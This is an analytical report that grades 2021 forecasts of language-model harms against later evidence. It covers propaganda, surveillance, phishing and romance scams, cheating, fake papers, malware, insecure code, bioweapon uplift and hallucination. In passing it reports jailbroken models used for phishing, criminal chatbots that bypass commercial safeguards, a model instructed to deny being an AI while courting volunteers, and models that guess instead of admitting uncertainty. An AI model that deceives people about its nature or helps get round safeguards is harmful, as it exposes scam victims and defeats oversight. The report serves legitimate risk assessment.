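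Reaching even 1% is difficult, because the conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes and took place in a paid survey. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through dense political argument with a machine. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but that could mean only that a post appeared in their feeds.

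*From Panic to Policy* (2024), a survey of research on foreign propaganda, finds that the apparent success of such propaganda depends on the audience's existing doubts about their country's institutions and leaders. It also notes that the US military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere with mixed results. Better-written messages would not have created the doubts that propaganda depends on. In a contested election, both sides can also use the same tools, and some of their effects will cancel out.

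A company that slanted its own general-purpose chatbot would be one large exception to the argument about reach. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to such chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the company would not need to draw them into a conversation, and its $r$ would be far above 1%. The 2026 preprint raises this possibility, noting that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

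### False majorities

The clearest case of the risk that Weidinger and colleagues ranked highest is an operation OpenAI named "Sneer Review". The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article that presented this fake criticism as a widespread backlash. UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) describes how Turing Institute researchers also saw AI bot farms posing as voters in 2024.

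Disinformation campaigns have long pasted the same message across many accounts, partly because people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when a language model rewords each copy. The posts then read like the independent views of many people, and anyone searching for identical wording will miss them.

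No one knows how often operators create false majorities. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) describes a campaign with links to the Chinese government as unprecedented in scale and precision, but a large operation can still convince few people. Successful cases also go unreported, because a convincing false majority looks like a real one. The claim is partly borne out. Operators have used the tactic as described, but nobody has shown that it distorted a public debate on the scale the forecasters feared. The claim that it was the biggest disinformation risk cannot be graded.

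### Text that is hard to detect

This forecast soon proved correct. In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool for recognising machine-written text. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

One workshop participant feared that platforms would have to fall back on metadata, information about a post other than its content. CSET also advised defenders to pursue fake accounts rather than try to determine who wrote the text. Investigators have largely worked this way, tracing networks of accounts, while developers search their own records of what users asked for. Carelessness also helps investigators, as when some operators in OpenAI's 2024 report posted the model's refusals along with its propaganda. Campaigns can therefore still be detected even when their text can't be identified as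 machine-written, though careless campaigns are easier to catch and are probably overrepresented in the record.

Detection also mattered less than the forecasters assumed. A second paper called *Generative Propaganda*, based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that deception was not the main purpose of AI propaganda. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as machine-written has not so far made it less persuasive. In their own study, participants could hardly tell when a human or machine conversation partner was giving them false information.

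### Surveillance and censorship

Surveillance, the last of the four malicious uses, has the least public evidence. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a government looking for dissent in a mass of messages has to sort them, which used to take huge numbers of human analysts. A language model can learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples, so it could do the sorting cheaply. They added that people who expect to be watched start to censor themselves.

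In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset that closely matches this description. It held 133,000 text examples, such as complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers, along with instructions for a language model to flag politically sensitive material. The latest entries were from December 2024. The leaked data did not show who had built the system or whose posts it had removed.

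OpenAI's threat reports describe similar work on surveillance. In February 2025 the company said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool to monitor social media. The users claimed the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool appeared to run on another developer's model. In October 2025 OpenAI described more users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

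These cases document tools and plans, but none identifies a person whom the authorities silenced or arrested because a language model flagged their words. Censorship has reached ordinary users through restrictions on what chatbots will say. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The DeepMind entry addresses this only indirectly, noting that censorship of the web can affect models trained on it.

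The forecast about surveillance and censorship was partly correct. It was mainly about models that search other people's writing, but the best-documented censorship is by chatbots that withhold information from their own users. This form may be better documented because it is easier for outsiders to observe. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question, while a security service that runs an open model on its own machines leaves no public record.

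## Fraud, impersonation and cheating

The DeepMind report's entry on fraud describes how language models could make scams more effective by personalising text, automating conversation with victims, and impersonating people. A model could learn from someone's past messages to write as that person, for example as a colleague or relative asking for money. The entry also has one sentence on cheating in exams and a longer warning about fake research papers.

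### Personalised phishing

Phishing emails try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing emails are written for one particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could research targets and write such emails without human help. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. A tool built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for information about each target, wrote a profile and then composed an email. Of the people who received these automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person could intervene in the model's work, and 12% in a control group that received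 ordinary spam.

With about 25 people in each group, the 54% figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the tool wrote a different one for each person. Participants had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, and they expected related emails, so they were probably easier to fool than strangers. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same sample size and click rates, so it doesn't count as a second experiment.

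Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test after the cut-off, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. It included 7,741 people and formed part of a university's security training. Given only an email address, their program read the first five search results for it and used freely available models to write a profile and an email. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by a model and 24.2% for emails personalised by a human. It made little difference whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so the gain came from personalisation, as the 2021 forecast had supposed, rather than from better prose.

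Personalising an email with a language model cost about three US cents, or 30 cents per click. Emails written by humans attracted more than twice as many clicks, but each would have to cost only about seven cents to match that cost per click. A criminal might still prefer to write by hand to a few valuable targets, but not to thousands. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, based on an economic model rather than criminals' actual earnings.

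Two smaller studies provide less evidence. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The study shows that such emails can fool older people, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI made them more effective. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 model-written emails and tended to find the more personalised ones less suspicious.

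The evidence partly supports the claim about personalised text. Personalisation works, and the 2026 experiment strengthens the evidence that it does, but participants in a study lose nothing by clicking. Nobody has measured how much money criminals have gained from personalisation.

### Conversations with victims

Romance-baiting scams are a good test of the claim about conversation because they consist almost entirely of text. The scammer befriends or courts a stranger for weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024,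 and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily operations.

Scam workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or used the model to translate and polish their own drafts. Some described trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. None reported that a model handled the weeks of trust-building by itself, and insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Senior staff took over to extract the money. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues had imagined a machine handling the first few exchanges and leaving the promising victims to humans. By 2025 a person usually stayed in the conversation throughout and used a model to write many of the messages.

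Gressel and colleagues also tested full automation. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was a language model. The researchers told the model to deny being an AI, and their software added typing errors and delays. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the model asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked, a difference of about six people. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the model's. The trial shows that a model can win a stranger's trust over several days, but not whether the stranger would then hand over their savings.

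Developers' threat reports from 2025 support the interviews. In February OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for romance-baiting scams. In August Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered scammers several models and advertised Claude as emotionally intelligent. In October OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to run them, although the company can count only the scammers it recognises.

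The claim about conversation is also partly correct. Criminals use models in long exchanges with victims, but mostly to help human workers write messages.

Anthropic's August report also describes employment fraud, which the DeepMind entry barely covers. North Korean operatives used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the daily work of remote jobs at American technology companies. According to Anthropic, some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. The closest match in the 2021 text is a warning that people may cheat by presenting a model's output as their own work.

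### Imitating a known person

The claim about writing style is ungradable because there is little public evidence that criminals train models on one person's old messages. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested a simpler form of impersonation, using emails that seemed to come from inside a large organisation, including some from a supervisor to staff. Model-written emails did about as well as human-written ones. But they imitated a role, which needs only a plausible business tone, rather than a particular person's writing habits.

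Criminals have stolen large sums by faking faces and voices. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to Dezeen. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he then made 15 transfers worth 25.6 million US dollars. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup later confirmed the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

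The Arup case resembles the DeepMind example of a scammer posing as a colleague, except that the written message alone did not convince the victim. The DeepMind report deliberately covered only language, so fraud with cloned voices and video counts as missed. A company that relied on the report to prepare for AI fraud would have watched for suspicious messages but had no warning about fake video calls.

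### What the loss figures can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, mainly from Americans. The totals below come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Year | Reported losses (billion US dollars) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | |
| 2021 | 6.9 | +64% |
| 2022 | 10.3 | +49% |
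| 2023 | 12.5 | +21% |
| 2024 | 16.6 | +33% |
| 2025 | 20.9 | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that period. Something other than chatbots was driving that growth, and may well have continued to. Cryptocurrency is one candidate, since complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion of losses in 2025. Complaints fell slightly in 2024, from about 880,000 to 860,000 (Axios, *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year*, 2025), so that year's rise in losses came from larger losses per complaint.

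According to the trade site PPC Land, the 2025 edition was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of 893 million dollars, or 4.3% of total losses. Investment scams made up 632 million dollars of this. Even if all the AI-related losses had been new in 2025, they would account for only about a fifth of that year's increase.

However, the 4.3% is not a reliable estimate of AI's share, because it depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise AI was involved, which would make the figure too low. It may also be inflated by losses to fake schemes that merely promised trading by AI. The category also mixes text with cloned voices and celebrity deepfakes. For business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to redirect payments, AI-related losses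 were 30 million dollars out of 3 billion. That is only slightly more than Arup lost in one fraud, which suggests either that such cases are rare or that American companies seldom recognise them.

Many scams that used AI would have succeeded without it, so even a perfect count of them would not show how much money AI had cost people. Suppose a language model increases victims' losses from a certain scam by 20%, from $100 to $120. Only a sixth of the $120 is due to the model. Nobody knows the real increase for any major type of fraud.

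Larger figures are mostly projections. Deloitte's Center for Financial Services forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses to 40 billion dollars by 2027, from 12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is nearly as large as all the losses reported to the FBI for that year, with or without AI, so the forecast can't be read as an estimate of AI's share. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at 6.3 billion dollars, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It scaled up the FBI's data to account for unreported crime, so its estimate has all the weaknesses of the 893 million figure.

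### Exams and coursework

Student cheating was one of the first widely noticed effects of ChatGPT. The *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that 88% of the 1,041 undergraduates surveyed had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of this use was not necessarily cheating, since common uses included explaining concepts and summarising articles. But 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work.

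Universities catch only a small part of AI cheating. *Thousands of UK university students caught cheating using AI*, a Guardian investigation from June 2025, counted almost 7,000 proven cases in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. The figures cover only the universities that answered the newspaper's requests, and many did not yet record AI misuse separately.

An experiment at the University of Reading suggests why the survey and the disciplinary records differ so much. Scarfe and colleagues submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence "infiltration" of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions. GPT-4's answers also received higher marks on average than those of real students. Students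 took these exams at home, unsupervised, and a supervised exam hall would have prevented this kind of cheating.

Software can now detect AI-written text better than the markers did. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays written for an English-language test. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector it tested made almost no errors on longer passages. OpenAI's failed detector of 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what was possible two years later.

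A detector with a low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 machine-written essays and 90 that students wrote themselves, so about one accusation in eleven will be false. A detector also cannot show whether a teacher had allowed the student to use AI.

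We know less about how much cheating models have added than about how often students use them. Students copied from each other and from websites long before ChatGPT, and *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee et al., 2024), which surveyed American high-school students before and after its release, found that overall rates of cheating had stayed about the same. Its data end in 2023, when far fewer students used the tools. The greater harm may be lost learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better than a control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse than that group on a later exam without it.

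Academic cheating is the clearest example of a harm that the fraud entry underweighted. Weidinger and colleagues identified it correctly, but their single sentence on it would have given a university no reason to redesign its assessments. The forecast did not depend on any new capability, since cheating required only fluent text, which GPT-3 could already produce.

### Fake research papers

The warning about fake research papers was better developed because it had a precedent. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 papers after discovering that a computer program had generated them. The text was nonsense and fairly easy to detect. Weidinger and colleagues thought language models could produce fakes that were harder to spot.

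Some fakes have still been easy to find. Haider and colleagues' *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024) found 139 questionable papers by searching for phrases that chatbots typically use, such as a reference to the date of their last update. Most were outside the major indexed journals. This kind of search misses fakes whose authors noticed and removed such phrases.

A less obvious kind of paper combines real data with a standard template. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, examined papers that each used a public American health survey to link a single factor to a disease. An average of four such papers a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, compared with 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. The researchers suspected that AI tools and paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made articles, were involved, but they could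 not show that a model had written any particular paper. Many of the findings may be false even if nobody invented the data.

Fraudulent use of language models in research is harder to isolate because many researchers use them honestly. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) estimated from sudden changes in word frequency that language models had been used on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Many of these researchers were probably only improving their English. The forecast about fake papers has partly come true. Fabricated and mass-produced papers have appeared, some with clear traces of a chatbot, but paper mills were already a large business before ChatGPT, and no one has established how much of their later growth depended on it.

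## Help with malicious code and weapons

Malicious code has to run, while a scam email or a student essay only has to read well. In a single paragraph in 2021, Weidinger and colleagues noted that a person still had to check and correct the code that a model wrote. They expected coding tools to need less of this work as models improved. People might then use the tools to make malware, which is software designed to spy, steal or cause damage, or to help create code for autonomous weapons.

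DeepMind's main example was polymorphic malware. Antivirus programs often recognise malware by comparing files with samples they have seen before. Polymorphic malware keeps changing its own code while doing the same job, so the comparison fails. A language model can write one program in many different ways, which might make those changes easier. The warning came from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code. But the paper made a more cautious claim than DeepMind's summary of it. OpenAI's researchers believed that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry" for malware, and wrote only that a more capable model "could conceivably" advance the polymorphic kind. They thought developers could manage the near-term threat by limiting access and monitoring for abuse.

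### Malware written with a chatbot's help

Criminals soon began selling their own chatbots. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot without ethical limits that was reportedly based on GPT-J, a free model from 2021. If so, buyers were paying for a weaker model than the free version of ChatGPT.

By 2025 this market had matured, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Sellers offered subscriptions, and some put advertisements in their free versions. Almost every notable product was marketed for phishing, and some also for writing malware. According to the tracker's February 2026 edition, one service, Xanthorox, was advertised as running on its own model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. These services made misuse more convenient, but their marketing is poor evidence of what customers achieved.

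Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a seller based in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired essential parts of it, including the encryption, without Claude. Skilled programmers had been selling ransomware for years, but now someone without their skills could make it.

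State-backed hackers needed such help less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says the company closed accounts belonging to five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to translate, search public information, find coding errors and write simple scripts. OpenAI concluded that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing tools. It had worked with Microsoft, which published its own findings the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024). Google reached a similar conclusion about misuse of Gemini during 2024. TechTarget reports that Google identified state-backed groups from more than 20 countries, but that none had found new techniques.

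OpenAI's assessment had hardly changed by October 2025. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals, and Korean- and Chinese-language operators, who used ChatGPT while developing malware. The model refused openly malicious requests, and much of the code it did provide would have been harmless if used by someone else. OpenAI found no evidence that the users had gained new offensive capabilities, and said in announcing the report that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster.

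The companies can't see what users do with the code elsewhere. Even if they are right that attackers gained no new capability, that is consistent with the DeepMind forecast that producing code would take less human effort. A group that could repair its software without help still benefits if the repair takes an hour instead of a day. Nobody has published a measurement of the time saved.

Relying on a chatbot can also expose attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the attackers' control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

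### Malware that calls a model while running

In 2025, investigators began to find malware that contacts a language model after infecting a computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed four such programs in November.

| Malware | What it uses a model for | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands to collect documents and system information | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected computer for more passwords and keys | Used in operations |
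| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing the scripts for a ransomware attack | Experimental |

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The model supplied short, routine commands that a programmer could have written into the malware beforehand, so victims lost much the same information as they would have to ordinary spyware.

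PROMPTFLUX comes closest to the polymorphic malware that OpenAI had warned about. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. But in the samples Google examined, its author had disabled the function that updated the program, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into a victim's network or device. Malware has been able to alter itself without language models since about 1990. Relying on a commercial model also gives malware a new weakness, because the provider can cut off its access, as Google did here. Researchers at New York University, not criminals, built PROMPTLOCK as a prototype.

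Google announced these findings as "a new operational phase of AI abuse", which is hard to reconcile with half the list being experimental. Google Threat Intelligence Group gave a more restrained assessment of the last quarter of 2025, saying it had still seen no breakthrough that changed the overall threat. It had found another program that requested code from Gemini, probably made by one person or a small group testing an idea.

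By the 2025 cut-off, the malware forecast had partly come true. People had made working malware with models' help, as the forecasters expected, but self-rewriting malware was still in development, and no one had shown how much extra damage models had caused. This assessment excludes attacks in which a model carried out the steps itself.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the forecast. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports the first zero-day exploit (code that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The evidence is that the code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have stopped them. Google also describes two programs used against Ukrainian organisations that contain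 large amounts of useless model-written code as camouflage. One checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. This technique is simpler than malware that rewrites itself, but it shows attackers using a model's output to hide malware in real operations.

Weidinger and colleagues also mentioned a less direct threat to security, which was that false reports of cyber threats might distract experts from real flaws. In an earlier study, experts had believed such reports written by GPT-2. Something similar has happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports the project had received that year were AI-generated junk. The senders seem to have wanted curl's cash rewards for finding flaws, rather than to sabotage the project.

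### Insecure code for honest developers

A coding tool can also weaken security when its user means no harm. Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University showed this in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, released in August 2021, four months before the DeepMind report. They gave GitHub's Copilot 89 programming tasks where a serious security flaw was easy to introduce. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. DeepMind's entry on malicious code does not address this problem.

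Models were still failing such tests in 2025. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, and 45% of the resulting code contained a security flaw. Newer and larger models were better at writing working code but not at writing secure code. For *BaxBench* (2025), Vero and colleagues asked models to write the server side of web applications and then attacked the results. On average, they could exploit about half of the programs that otherwise worked.

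*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 200 tasks from real open-source projects. A coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions to 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about five in six of the working solutions were vulnerable. The researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability, so the result does not show that people would have done better. All these tests concentrate on situations where mistakes are likely, so their percentages do not estimate how much AI-written code in general is insecure.

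Experiments comparing programmers with and without a model have had mixed results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C and found that those with an assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than that of students without one. Both experiments used early models and small groups.

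Some of this insecure code has reached the public. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported on a scan of 1,645 web applications made with Lovable, a service that builds software from a description in ordinary language. Of these, 170, or about one in ten, exposed users' personal data. An employee of Replit, a competitor, ran the scan, and exposure does not prove that anyone stole the data. But many of Lovable's customers can't program, so they are unlikely to notice such a flaw. The malicious-code entry did not include this harm, although researchers had already measured it in 2021.

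### Weapons and dangerous knowledge

The DeepMind entry has "weapons" in its title but covers only software, and its discussion of weapons is little more than a claim that generated code might end up in autonomous weapon systems. This claim can't be graded, because the entry does not explain how a language model would change the development of such weapons, and armed forces rarely disclose who or what wrote their code.

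The entry on sensitive information is more relevant to dangerous knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model could give users facts they could not otherwise find, or infer secrets by combining data. Their examples include security flaws, military strategy, business secrets and methods of suicide. Neither entry mentions biological or chemical weapons, although the general argument could apply to them.

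At least one case has involved explosives. According to police, a soldier who caused an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him already public information, along with warnings. The case fits the entry's argument about access to information, but nobody has shown that he would have failed without a chatbot.

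Developers' concern has since centred on biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In a small trial run by Anthropic, people using the model had scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These precautions show that the companies could not rule out a danger, which is much weaker than evidence that the danger was real.

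Written plans also leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do such work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

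The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was

$$RR = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

The ratio is below 1, so the group with models did slightly worse. But with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

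Participants with language models had numerically higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference was also not statistically significant. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that people with models tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows physical techniques better than text does.

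The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices a very large benefit, but it can't exclude a moderate one. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes. The participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into distinct tasks.

There is no public record of a biological or chemical attack by the end of 2025 that depended on a language model, so this risk cannot be graded. Preventing such an attack had still become a major part of developers' safety work, and neither DeepMind entry indicated that it would.

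## False answers given in good faith

A language model can also do harm when nobody intends it. In its misinformation category, the DeepMind report described people who ask an ordinary question and believe a false answer. Weidinger and colleagues expected this because a model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be untrue.

### Likely sentences and true ones

Language models give false answers partly because their training text includes novels, jokes, outdated facts and deliberate lies. But removing every false sentence would not solve the problem. A model that has learned from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat" because it fits the pattern, even if Leila has no cat. Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true only at certain times. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that larger models alone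 would not fix this.

The 2021 forecasts relied partly on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues' explanation was that a model that learns its training text better also learns its misconceptions better.

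That pattern did not extend to factual questions in general. By June 2022, Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that larger models did better on such questions overall, and wrote only that size would "likely" be insufficient. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* later reported that the company's larger models, without web access, answered more questions correctly than its smaller ones on a test of short factual questions.

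In 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small models in *Why language models hallucinate*. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Result | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, but it made about a third as many errors because it declined to answer half the time. OpenAI says models guess because they are usually ranked only on how many answers they get right, which rewards guessing. If models gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4. The 2021 forecast did not mention this incentive, but it was right that making models larger would not be enough, since the improvement on this test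 came from declining to answer more often.

### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, is one of the largest studies of AI answers to news questions published by the end of 2025. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated fact from opinion.

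They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes faults other than false statements. The most common fault was sourcing (31%), which includes giving no source or citing one that does not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

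The error rate depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, which is consistent with the DeepMind argument about facts that change over time. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

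The journalists who rated the answers work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. The assistants were also prompted to use those organisations' material where possible, so an ordinary user's question might produce different faults. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

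Two tests from 2026, after the cut-off, had more favourable results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search results, although the AI summaries above those results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of them accurately, but some gave outdated figures as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

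Models have spread false information, as forecast. Weidinger and colleagues also feared that this would weaken trust across society, and that forecast can't be graded. The nearest evidence is a BBC survey in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, but people's predictions about their own reactions are weak evidence of what they will do.

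### Invented cases in court

Legal harm is unusually easy to document, because a judge who finds a false citation often writes about it in a public ruling. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of such rulings. It covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few where AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

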